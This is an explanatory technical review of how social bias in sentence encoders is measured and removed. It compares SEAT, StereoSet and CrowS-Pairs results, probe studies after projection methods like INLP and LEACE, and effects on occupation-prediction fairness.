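SEAT compares vectors, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure which of two sentences is more probable under a language model. North American crowd workers wrote the stereotypes in both of these benchmarks.

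A StereoSet item is a sentence with a gap and three possible completions. For "Our housekeeper is ___", the stereotypical completion is "Mexican", the anti-stereotypical one is "American", and the unrelated one is "computer". The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model rates the stereotypical completion as more probable than the anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal is 50%. The language-modelling score is the percentage of items for which the model rates a sensible completion as more probable than the unrelated one, and higher is better.

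A CrowS-Pairs item is a pair of sentences that differ in one or a few words. In one pair, the stereotypical sentence is "People who live in trailers are alcoholics", and the other sentence replaces "trailers" with "mansions". The score is again the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%.

Meade and colleagues decide which sentence a model prefers by hiding the word that differs and comparing the probabilities of "trailers" and "mansions". This favors whichever word is more common in general. The original scoring rule instead keeps "trailers" or "mansions" in place and compares how well the model predicts the words the two sentences share.

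The choice of rule can change the results substantially. Sharma, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models*, used the original rule and got scores of 58.14 for race and 71.43 for religion from the smaller BERT without debiasing, which makes it much more biased about religion. Meade and colleagues used the other rule and got 62.33 and 62.86, which makes it about equally biased on both.

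To be tested on these benchmarks, a projection method must also be applied to the token vectors, not just the finished sentence embedding, because the model predicts words from token vectors. When the sentence embedding is the average of the token vectors, projecting before or after averaging gives the same embedding, as explained above. But the benchmarks measure how the projection changes word predictions, and a search engine that compares sentence embeddings doesn't predict words.

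### Do the three tests agree?

The table shows Meade and colleagues' results for BERT and GPT-2. "Better" means closer to zero for the average SEAT score and closer to 50% for the other two tests.

| Model and bias | Method | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | Sentence-Debias | Better | Better (60.28 to 59.37) | Better (57.25 to 52.29) |
| BERT, gender | INLP | Better | Better (60.28 to 57.25) | Better (57.25 to 51.15) |
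| BERT, race | Sentence-Debias | Slightly better | Worse (57.03 to 57.78) | Worse (62.33 to 62.72) |
| BERT, race | INLP | Worse | Worse (57.03 to 57.29) | Worse (62.33 to 67.96) |
| BERT, religion | Sentence-Debias | Better | Better (59.70 to 58.73) | Worse (62.86 to 63.81) |
| BERT, religion | INLP | Better | Worse (59.70 to 60.31) | Better (62.86 to 60.95) |
| GPT-2, gender | Sentence-Debias | Worse | Better (62.65 to 56.05) | Better (56.87 to 56.11) |
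| GPT-2, gender | INLP | Slightly worse | Better (62.65 to 60.17) | Better (56.87 to 53.44) |
| GPT-2, race | Sentence-Debias | Better | Better (58.90 to 56.43) | Better (59.69 to 55.43) |
| GPT-2, race | INLP | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged (58.90 to 58.96) | Unchanged (59.69) |
| GPT-2, religion | Sentence-Debias | Worse | Better (63.26 to 59.62) | Worse (62.86 to 35.24) |
| GPT-2, religion | INLP | Almost unchanged | Worse (63.26 to 63.95) | Better (62.86 to 61.90) |

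For gender in BERT, both methods improve the results on all three tests. Across BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, both methods also lower the gender score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in all 16 cases. Two of these drops count as worse only because ALBERT already scored 48.09 on CrowS-Pairs and moved further below 50.

Sentence-Debias worsens GPT-2's gender bias score on SEAT but improves it on the other two benchmarks. Before debiasing, GPT-2 showed a gender bias on StereoSet but not on SEAT, and Sentence-Debias roughly halved the StereoSet score's distance from 50%, the unbiased score. SEAT was probably the misleading test here.

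For race, Sentence-Debias improves BERT's SEAT score very slightly but makes its other two scores slightly worse. It also raises the race score on StereoSet for ALBERT and RoBERTa, so GPT-2 is the only model it helps on that benchmark. These results fit the earlier suspicion that the word list for race captures something else, such as geography.

Four models, three kinds of bias and two methods give 24 combinations. SEAT and StereoSet move in the same direction in 11 of them and in opposite directions in 13, which is about what chance would produce. SEAT and CrowS-Pairs move in the same direction in 11 and in opposite directions in 12, and CrowS-Pairs doesn't change in the remaining one. Many of the changes are tiny, which adds noise to these counts. Still, only 5 of the 24 combinations improve on all three tests, and four of those concern gender.

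SEAT and CrowS-Pairs also give conflicting results for methods that retrain BERT instead of using projection. Gandhi and colleagues compare several of these, including AutoDebias, which trains the model to give similar predictions for different groups, and PCGU, which adjusts only selected weights. For race, AutoDebias and PCGU score 47.51 and 54.77 on CrowS-Pairs, both much closer to 50 than unmodified BERT's score in Meade and colleagues' tests. Their SEAT scores for race are 0.77 and 0.79, both worse than BERT's 0.620.

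The choice of test also limits which methods can be compared. SEAT cannot evaluate Self-Debias, but Self-Debias lowered BERT's and GPT-2's scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for all three kinds of bias. Meade and colleagues judged it the strongest of the five methods they compared.

### How a useless model gets a perfect score

A model that chose at random between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions would be expected to get the ideal stereotype score of 50%, but it would be useless as a language model. Meade and colleagues point out that a debiasing method can therefore improve the score by damaging the model, so they also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text.

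They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words. For BERT, which processes text in both directions, they computed a similar measure by hiding each word in turn. The table shows the results after debiasing for gender, with StereoSet's language-modelling score for comparison.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Language-modelling score (higher is better) |
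|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.47 | 84.17 |
| BERT with Sentence-Debias | 4.48 | 84.20 |
| BERT with INLP | 6.15 | 80.63 |
| GPT-2 | 30.2 | 91.01 |
| GPT-2 with Sentence-Debias | 65.5 | 87.43 |
| GPT-2 with INLP | 42.5 | 91.62 |

Sentence-Debias leaves BERT's predictions almost intact, so damage to the model can't explain BERT's better scores. But it more than doubles GPT-2's perplexity, which is a lot of damage for a method that usually deletes a single direction. Perhaps the direction that PCA found in GPT-2 matters for predicting words in general, not only for gender.

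A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement in GPT-2 could come from guessing. Suppose debiasing made the model answer a share $q$ of the items at random and changed nothing else. A random answer counts towards either score half the time, so a score of $s$ would become

$$s'=(1-q)\,s+50\,q$$

The fall in GPT-2's language-modelling score from 91.01 to 87.43 corresponds to a $q$ of about 9%. Guessing on 9% of the items would lower the stereotype score from 62.65 only to about 61.5, but it fell to 56.05, so most of the improvement probably has another cause. By the same calculation, guessing accounts for about a third of the improvement for BERT with INLP. Both estimates of the effect of guessing may be too low, because choosing between "Mexican" and "American" is a finer judgement than rejecting "computer", and damage to the model could affect it more.

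StereoSet has a combined score intended to prevent this problem, the idealised CAT score. As Sharma and colleagues explain, it multiplies the language-modelling score $l$ by a term that is highest when the stereotype score $s$ is 50:

$$\text{ICAT}=l\cdot\frac{\min(s,\,100-s)}{50}$$

A perfect model gets a combined score of 100 and a random one gets 50. The combined score doesn't reflect all the damage, so perplexity has to be checked separately. With the figures above, Sentence-Debias raises GPT-2's score from 68.0 to 76.9, even though the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubles.

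### Small test sets

Only 105 of the 1,508 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs concern religion, and the rest cover eight other kinds of bias. A model that chose at random on each of the 105 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from the ideal of 50%. StereoSet's test set is about four times as large overall, but only around 4% of StereoSet is about religion.

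Converting the percentages back into numbers of pairs shows how small some of the changes are. The published scores are consistent with about 262 pairs for gender and 515 for race. Sentence-Debias changed BERT's results on CrowS-Pairs as follows:

| Bias | Pairs | Stereotype preferred before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 262 | 150 | 137 |
| Race | 515 | 321 | 323 |
| Religion | 105 | 66 | 67 |

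The method did not help with race or religion. The scores for both were worse, but they come from two pairs for race and one for religion, which is too few to be evidence of harm.

The improvement for gender is a net change of 13 pairs, and its reliability depends on how many pairs changed in each direction, which Meade and colleagues did not publish. If 13 pairs moved away from the stereotype and none moved towards it, the improvement would be clear, but if 37 moved away and 24 moved towards it, the same net change could plausibly be chance. The improvement recurs across models and on both benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than its size in any one test.

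Chance doesn't explain everything, however. Sentence-Debias lowered the religion score from 62.86 to 35.24 in GPT-2 and from 60.00 to 25.71 in ALBERT, net changes of 29 and 36 pairs out of 105. Meade and colleagues suggest that such large swings are due to the small number of examples, but random changes would rarely produce a net change this large, even if every pair changed. A systematic effect seems more likely. Many pairs about religion presumably differ in a word such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and the method deletes a direction that separates these words. That could make one religion's name more probable than another's in nearly every sentence, whatever its topic.

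Randomness in training also makes the scores uncertain. Meade and colleagues repeated the two retraining methods, CDA and dropout, with three random seeds each. The standard deviation of the StereoSet scores was usually below 0.6 points, but for ALBERT it reached 2.1. They also cite Aribandi and colleagues' finding that scores on both benchmarks vary between copies of BERT trained in the same way. The fall of 0.91 points in BERT's gender score on StereoSet after Sentence-Debias is therefore too small to be strong evidence of debiasing by itself.

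### Kinds of transfer these experiments leave untested

SEAT tests sentence embeddings on artificial sentences, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test word predictions on more natural ones. Someone who debiases a search engine needs to know how biased its sentence embeddings of ordinary text are afterward, and none of these experiments measures that. Running SEAT on sentences from Reddit before and after projection could measure it. Husse and Spitz used Reddit sentences, but only on encoders without debiasing.

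These experiments also don't test whether a direction found in one encoder works in another. Liang and colleagues left open whether any method could avoid re-estimating the direction after fine-tuning.

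## Is the bias gone from the embeddings, or only hidden from the test?

Much of the bias is only hidden from the test. After post-hoc debiasing, researchers can usually still train a small model, called a probe, to predict a person's gender from the vectors, or how stereotypically male or female a job is. Most linear probes fail after INLP or LEACE, but small neural networks still recover the information.

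### Stereotypes among neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two sets of debiased word vectors. One was GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in one coordinate that users can drop. The other was word2vec after Hard-Debias. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and measured each remaining word's original bias along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

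They ran three kinds of experiment on the debiased vectors:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters, without giving it the labels. Random sorting would match the original bias about half the time.
- **Classification.** They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000.
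- **Neighbours.** They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours were originally male-biased, and correlated this with the word's own original bias.

| Measure | word2vec | After Hard-Debias | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the matching cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
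| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Every figure falls after debiasing, but most fall only a little. The reason is that removing the gender direction hardly changes how close neutral words are to one another. If $u$ and $v$ are word vectors of length 1 and $g$ is the gender direction, projection changes their dot product to

$$\hat u\cdot\hat v=u\cdot v-(u\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

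Even if two words each have a fairly large gender component of 0.3, removing it lowers their dot product by only 0.09. "Nurse" therefore stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", even though it ends up no closer to "she" than to "he".

The word-level association test also detected bias that Hard-Debias left. Gonen and Goldberg ran three gender tests with first names instead of words like "he" and "girl", which Hard-Debias handles explicitly. All three associations were still significant at the 0.05 level, though one only barely (p = 0.047).

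Some of the clustering has little to do with stereotypes. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding will put sports terms near each other, even if it has no gender direction.

### The occupation probe for sentence embeddings

Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the smaller BERT in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*. They used Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of occupations, which rates how stereotypically male or female each one is. They put the occupations into neutral sentences, encoded the sentences, and trained a probe to predict the ratings from the embeddings while keeping BERT fixed.

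The linear probe was a single artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The nonlinear probe had three layers of 20 neurons before the output. The loss is the probe's mean squared error on test data, so a higher loss means the probe recovered less of the stereotype. Guessing the average rating every time gives a loss of 0.0197.

| Version of BERT | Probe | No debiasing | Sentence-Debias | INLP |
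|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Linear | 0.0047 | 0.0046 | 0.0157 |
| Not fine-tuned | Nonlinear | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| Fine-tuned on CoLA | Linear | 0.0068 | 0.0071 | 0.0164 |
| Fine-tuned on CoLA | Nonlinear | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0059 |
| Fine-tuned on SST-2 | Linear | 0.0047 | 0.0048 | 0.0154 |
| Fine-tuned on SST-2 | Nonlinear | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |
| Fine-tuned on QNLI | Linear | 0.0103 | 0.0108 | 0.0166 |
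| Fine-tuned on QNLI | Nonlinear | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0029 |

Dividing a loss by 0.0197 gives the share of the variation in ratings that the probe fails to explain. On BERT without fine-tuning, the linear probe explains 76% of the variation before debiasing and 77% after Sentence-Debias, while the nonlinear probe explains about 90% in both cases. Liang and colleagues found that Sentence-Debias lowered the average SEAT score of the same version of BERT by 28%. The experiments used different text and slightly different word lists, but together they suggest that the SEAT score can fall substantially while stereotypes remain as easy to predict as before.

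Sentence-Debias usually deletes one direction, and a linear probe can use all the others. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, illustrate how widely BERT spreads gender information. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and fitted linear classifiers to its vectors for gendered words. The most informative of the 768 coordinates predicted gender with 77% accuracy by itself, but a classifier that used only the other 767 still scored above 92%, almost the same as with all 768. Removing one direction can still be enough to stop linear predictors, as a theorem in *LEACE* shows, because a direction can combine all the coordinates, but PCA may not find the right direction.

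INLP does much better against the linear probe, which explains only 16% to 22% of the variation after debiasing. The nonlinear probe still explains 85% to 94% on three of the four versions of BERT. The exception is BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, where INLP raises the nonlinear loss from 0.0032 to 0.0059. The standard deviation of that result is 0.0052 over five runs, so the improvement is very uncertain.

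On SST-2 and QNLI, the nonlinear probe's loss is lower after INLP than before. A projection can't add information to a vector, so either the probe was easier to train on the projected vectors or the difference is noise. Either way, small differences between nonlinear losses mean little. The large gap between INLP's linear and nonlinear results is more convincing because it appears in all four versions.

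Kenneweg and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in these ones. Their method trains BERT further so that a sentence and its gender-swapped copy get similar embeddings, so it isn't post-hoc. It raised both losses to 0.0159 on BERT without fine-tuning, and to about the level of guessing on QNLI (0.0202 and 0.0191). On SST-2 the losses reached only 0.0099 and 0.0086. The team acknowledges that the method doesn't reliably erase all the information.

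One of their results also shows why accuracy can be a misleading measure of erasure. After their method, a nonlinear classifier labelled occupations as male or female with 83.75% accuracy, down from 99.84%. Always answering "male" would have scored 83.33%, so the stereotype appears to be gone, but the regression losses show that a probe could still explain about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

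### How information survives every linear erasure

Two groups can have the same average vector and still be perfectly distinguishable. Suppose an encoder produces these four vectors:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The male and female averages are equal, so these vectors already meet LEACE's condition for stopping linear predictors, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for both male sentences and −1 for both female ones, so it still reveals the gender every time.

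A small neural network can do much the same. If the coordinates are $x$ and $y$, it can compute

$$|x+y|-|x-y|$$

which is 2 for the male sentences and −2 for the female ones. This takes only four neurons that replace negative numbers with zero, two for each absolute value.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a pattern like this to show that even a linear classifier can leak gender if it has more than two classes. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. Suppose there are four classes, with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The classifier then assigns each of the four vectors in the example to a different class. Two classes contain only male sentences and two contain only female ones, so the predicted class reveals the gender.

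The classifier computes a weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the highest sum, which is a nonlinear step. With only two classes, its predictions provably can't leak gender, under certain assumptions about the classifier. With more classes a leak is possible, so linear guarding doesn't guarantee that, say, a classifier for 28 professions ignores gender. The multiclass result doesn't show how often real embeddings contain a pattern that allows such a leak.

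### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) measured both a bias score and how much gender information could still be recovered from the same debiased GloVe vectors, which is the most direct comparison of the two. They erased gender with a linear method and with several kernel methods, which remove a direction from an expanded set of nonlinear features, such as products of coordinates.

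In one word-level association test, which compares male and female names with science and arts, the effect size fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on the method, and the association was no longer significant (p = 0.08 or 0.09). But after every method, a neural network with one hidden layer could still tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with 97% accuracy, compared with over 99% for classifiers run on the original vectors. Someone who looked only at the association test would have concluded that erasure had removed about half the bias.

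Nonlinear erasure didn't help here because it worked only against the kind of classifier it was designed to defeat. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings averaged 59% accuracy. Changing that classifier's settings raised its accuracy to 98%.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* provides similar evidence for BERT's [CLS] vectors, using almost 400,000 biographies from BiasInBios. A nonlinear probe predicted the person's gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure and 98.6% after LEACE. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5%. LEACE did make gender harder to learn. The minimum description length, which is higher when a probe needs more data or effort to predict the labels, rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. The paper's own nonlinear method raised it to about 190 kilobits.

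The pattern also holds for a label related to race. The paper tested embeddings of tweets written in African American English or standard American English. A nonlinear probe identified the dialect with 88.0% accuracy before erasure and 84.5% after LEACE, compared with 50% by chance.

### What nonlinear erasure costs

The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* can bring gender prediction close to chance, but it also loses information about occupations. It applies a version of LEACE before its own projection, and the user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep.

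| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE alone) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Keeping 150 dimensions brings gender accuracy to within 2.4 points of guessing but lowers occupation accuracy by 14.5 points. Keeping only 50 dimensions brings gender accuracy little closer to guessing and lowers occupation accuracy by another 11.4 points.

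*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) reports a much better compromise. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, its method lowers gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%, without using profession labels. At a similar gender accuracy, Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, keeps profession accuracy at about 61% when trained with profession labels and 56% without them. With vectors from a small Llama model, the new method keeps profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy is also higher, at about 63%.

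The new method provably removes all gender information under ideal conditions. One condition is that everything else in the vector is statistically independent of gender. That can't be strictly true of these biographies, because gender is correlated with profession. In the paper's simulations, small departures from independence did little harm. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal conditions, so the evidence that the method works in practice still comes mainly from probes.

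Like SEAT, probes can show that information is present but not that it is absent. Kaneko and Bollegala describe an earlier example: Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to prevent a classifier from detecting a protected attribute. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors still recovered the attribute well. The 56% accuracy from 2026 could likewise rise with a better probe.

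### Does recoverable gender matter?

A defender of projection could reply that recovering gender from an embedding doesn't show that the embedding contains a harmful association. This is a strong reply to the biography results. Biographies usually contain words such as "she" and "his", and the probe's 99.4% accuracy suggests that it was mostly detecting them. Those words give factual information about the person, and keeping that information in the vector isn't stereotyping.

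The reply also somewhat weakens the evidence from the occupation probe. Someone who knew what nurses and carpenters do could probably guess how people would rate the two jobs. An embedding that represents the jobs accurately may therefore let a flexible probe predict the ratings, even if each job is equally close to men and women in the embedding. Raising the nonlinear loss all the way to 0.0197 might require erasing much of what distinguishes one job from another.

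But a system can discriminate without an explicit link between a job and a gender. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that learns from biased hiring decisions to favour men's CVs. It can do this without the word "he" if other words more common on men's CVs still lie close together.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested whether the gender information recoverable from a model's vectors predicts its bias in a task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original training data or data altered to reduce bias, and then measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the model's vectors. One of their measures of task bias was the correlation between the share of women in a profession and the gap in the model's accuracy between women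 and men in that profession.

| Training data | Ease of extracting gender | Bias in the task | Bias with a retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women in each profession | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the data by dropping some biographies more than halved the bias in the task, but gender remained almost as easy to extract. Retraining only the final classification layer brought most of the bias back. This is the best evidence that leftover gender information is a risk, because a new classifier can use information that the old one ignored.

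The last row limits the argument, because removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract but barely reduced the bias by this measure. Orgad and colleagues still found that ease of extraction reflected debiasing better than CEAT, the association test based on natural sentences. CEAT scores were 0.22 for the first two models and 0.23 for the third, so they hardly distinguished the models. None of these models used post-hoc projection, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Sentence-Debias or INLP.

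According to *The Birth of Bias* (2022), debiasing a model's internal vectors can reduce bias in a task only if the model's behaviour depends on the part that changed. In the small language model the paper studied, altering gender information in the input word vectors did affect downstream bias.

How much the leftover information matters therefore depends on how the vectors are used. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity isn't trained on the vectors, so a pattern that only a neural network can decode should have little effect on its rankings. The rankings may still be affected by which neutral words lie close together. A classifier trained on the vectors can use anything a probe can recover, and will tend to do so if it helps predict the labels in its training data.

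## What happens when debiased embeddings are used in a task?

Debiasing usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Erasing a group attribute from fixed embeddings can make a classifier's results more equal between groups, though the evidence for gender is mixed. When researchers debias the encoder and then fine-tune it, the gap in results between men and women hardly changes.

### Accuracy with fixed embeddings

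Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each task, applied Sentence-Debias to the resulting embeddings, and trained a linear classifier on the debiased vectors. They did the same with ELMo, but without fine-tuning it.

| Task | BERT | BERT with Sentence-Debias | ELMo | ELMo with Sentence-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.7 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 57.6 | 55.4 | 39.1 | 37.1 |
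| QNLI (question answering) | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |

The SST-2 and QNLI scores are percentages of correct answers. The CoLA score is a correlation between the model's judgements and the correct ones, multiplied by 100.

Liang and colleagues call the losses small, which is fair for QNLI. On film reviews, however, BERT's error rate rises from 7.3% to 10.9%, an increase of about half. That is a lot for a method that usually deletes one direction. LEACE also deletes one direction for gender, and it barely lowered accuracy at predicting occupations.

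Liang and colleagues suggest that the labels in sentiment datasets correlate with gender, so debiasing removes a clue the classifier had used. If so, debiasing should cause part of the loss. But ELMo improved slightly on the same reviews, which doesn't fit this explanation. The loss could also come from the centring problem. After fine-tuning on reviews, BERT's vectors probably differ mainly in whether the review is positive. If the code subtracted the wrong mean before PCA, the direction it deleted may have carried some of that information.

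"Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" suggests that projection may create a mismatch between a pronoun and the rest of its sentence, which matters more for CoLA than for other tasks because CoLA involves judging grammar.

### Accuracy when fine-tuning comes afterwards

Meade and colleagues instead debiased each model for gender first and then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks that includes the three above. The table gives average scores over three training runs, with and without the WNLI task.

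| Model | Tasks | No debiasing | Sentence-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | All nine | 77.74 | 77.81 | 76.76 |
| BERT | Without WNLI | 82.00 | 82.03 | 82.24 |
| ALBERT | All nine | 79.10 | 78.46 | 79.82 |
| ALBERT | Without WNLI | 83.59 | 83.28 | 83.87 |
| RoBERTa | All nine | 81.28 | 81.40 | 81.22 |
| RoBERTa | Without WNLI | 84.40 | 84.54 | 84.33 |
| GPT-2 | All nine | 73.01 | 72.63 | 73.06 |
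| GPT-2 | Without WNLI | 76.74 | 76.90 | 77.03 |

BERT's average score drops by a full point with INLP, but the whole drop comes from WNLI, where its score falls from 43.66 to 32.86. WNLI has only 71 validation examples and two possible answers, and even unmodified BERT scores below chance on it. On the other eight tasks, BERT does slightly better with INLP than without it. Neither projection method lowers any model's average on those eight tasks by more than about 0.3 points.

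*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger drop in BERT's average on the same eight tasks after Sentence-Debias, from 81.8 to 79.4. About 0.4 points of this drop seem to come from two transposed numbers in the results for one task, but the score on CoLA also fell from 56.5 to 50.5. Both teams averaged three runs and their unmodified models scored about the same, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between their results. The teams may have applied the projection differently.

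### How fine-tuning can restore what projection removed

In Liang and colleagues' set-up, the classifier receives fixed vectors and can't recover anything the projection deleted. Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the classifier, so the encoder can learn to store the same information elsewhere.

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, the first for gender and the second for occupation, and the projection sets the first to zero. A female nurse at (1, 5) and a male nurse at (−1, 5) both become (0, 5). If gender helps to predict the training labels, fine-tuning can move the original vectors to (1, 5.5) and (−1, 4.5). The projection still sets the first number to zero, but the second now encodes gender as well as occupation.

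Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets debiased models relearn whatever a task requires, which would explain why GLUE scores barely change. Fine-tuning could also undo the debiasing. According to He and colleagues, a 2022 study by Kaneko and colleagues found that debiased language models can relearn social biases during ordinary fine-tuning. GLUE measures only accuracy, so a stable score after debiasing is not evidence that the model is less biased.

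### Measuring bias in occupation prediction

The most common test of whether debiasing helps in a task is BiasInBios, the dataset for predicting occupations from biographies. For each occupation, researchers calculate the true positive rate, the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, separately for women and men. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 10 points. The gaps for all occupations $y$ in a set $Y$ can be combined as

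$$\text{Gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{women}}-\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{men}}\right)^2}$$

Squaring the differences stops a gap in favour of men in one occupation from cancelling a gap in favour of women in another.

A classifier can ignore gender and still have different error rates for men and women. For example, women's biographies might describe the same job in words that the classifier recognises less well. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring gender does not in general guarantee equal error rates, although they found that the two tend to go together.

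### Erasing gender from fixed embeddings

To use INLP in a classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues train the whole network on the task, apply INLP to the vectors that enter its last layer, and then retrain only that layer, so the rest of the network can't relearn gender.

He et al. list an accuracy of 70.5% and a gap of 6.7 points for INLP on BiasInBios, compared with 84.1% and 14.4 points for ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The comparison is approximate because they took the INLP figures from a later paper by Ravfogel's team and measured BERT themselves. Lower accuracy can itself narrow the gap, but it probably explains only a small part of the difference, because the gap would still have been about 12 points if every true positive rate had fallen in proportion to accuracy. R-LACE, a related linear method from the same paper, kept accuracy at 85.0% but only narrowed the gap to 11.5 points.

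*Shielded Representations* reports the same trade-off for INLP on frozen BERT and RoBERTa, where it narrows the gap but lowers accuracy. The paper suggests that accuracy falls because every round of INLP deletes dimensions. When the encoders were fine-tuned for the task, the existing methods it tested barely reduced the gap. This may be because fine-tuning organises the vectors around the occupations the model will predict, including its biased predictions. Deleting a gender direction afterwards may be too late to remove that bias.

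Older evidence from word vectors also suggests that the choice of method matters. According to Tokpo and colleagues, whose study is described next, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found that ordinary Hard-Debias could make occupation prediction less fair, while a stronger version gave the fairest results and kept accuracy high.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested Sentence-Debias and two methods that retrain the encoder, Context-Debias and CDA. They fine-tuned each debiased model on biographies from 14 occupations, the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. They measured the difference in true positive rates and how much a prediction changed when they swapped the gendered words and names in a biography.

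The table shows the results for the larger BERT. The SEAT scores use each word's own vector instead of a sentence vector.

| Method | SEAT effect size | Gap in true positive rates | Change after swapping gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.675 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Sentence-Debias | 1.675 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Context-Debias | 0.260 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

None of the methods meaningfully changed the gap in true positive rates. The differences between methods are far smaller than the margins of error, which are 0.02 to 0.03. For the larger ALBERT, Sentence-Debias changed the gap from 0.138 to 0.145, also well within the margin. Accuracy stayed at about 98% with every method.

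Sentence-Debias made predictions much less sensitive to gender, cutting the average change in predictions when gender was swapped by 86% for BERT and 88% for ALBERT. This is useful if the concern is that replacing "she" with "he" could change a decision about the same person. It is also expected, since the method is fitted on gender-swapped sentences.

The two measures differ because real biographies of men and women differ in more than pronouns and names. Tokpo and colleagues also trained unmodified BERT on biographies without names or gendered words, which lowered the gap only from 0.135 to 0.125. Training on both original and swapped biographies lowered it to 0.122. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from other differences, such as the subjects the biographies mention or how they describe the work.

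This suggests that relearning isn't the whole reason Sentence-Debias failed to narrow the gap. If fine-tuning had fully restored the model's use of pronouns, swapping them would have changed its predictions as much as before. The classifier relied much less on explicit gender but still recognised men and women in the same occupation at different rates.

On a second task, detecting toxic comments, Sentence-Debias again reduced BERT's sensitivity to swapped gender, from 0.116 to 0.069. But the gap in true positive rates between comments about women and comments about men rose from 0.044 to 0.074. Each gap has a margin of error of 0.02, so this is weak evidence that debiasing widened the gap, and there is no sign that it narrowed it.

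Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining debiased encoders with changes to the training data. They got their smallest gap for BERT on the biographies, 0.116, by using CDA on both the encoder and the task data, but even this improvement of 0.019 is no larger than the margins of error.

### A second comparison on the same task

He et al. fine-tuned the smaller BERT on BiasInBios after applying several debiasing methods. They proposed their own method, MABEL, which trains BERT further on sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, along with gender-swapped copies of those pairs.

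| Method | Accuracy | Men's accuracy minus women's | Gap across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 1.19 points | 14.4 points |
| Sentence-Debias | 83.6% | 1.18 points | 14.4 points |
| Context-Debias | 83.7% | 0.93 points | 13.7 points |
| FairFil | 83.2% | 0.75 points | 14.2 points |
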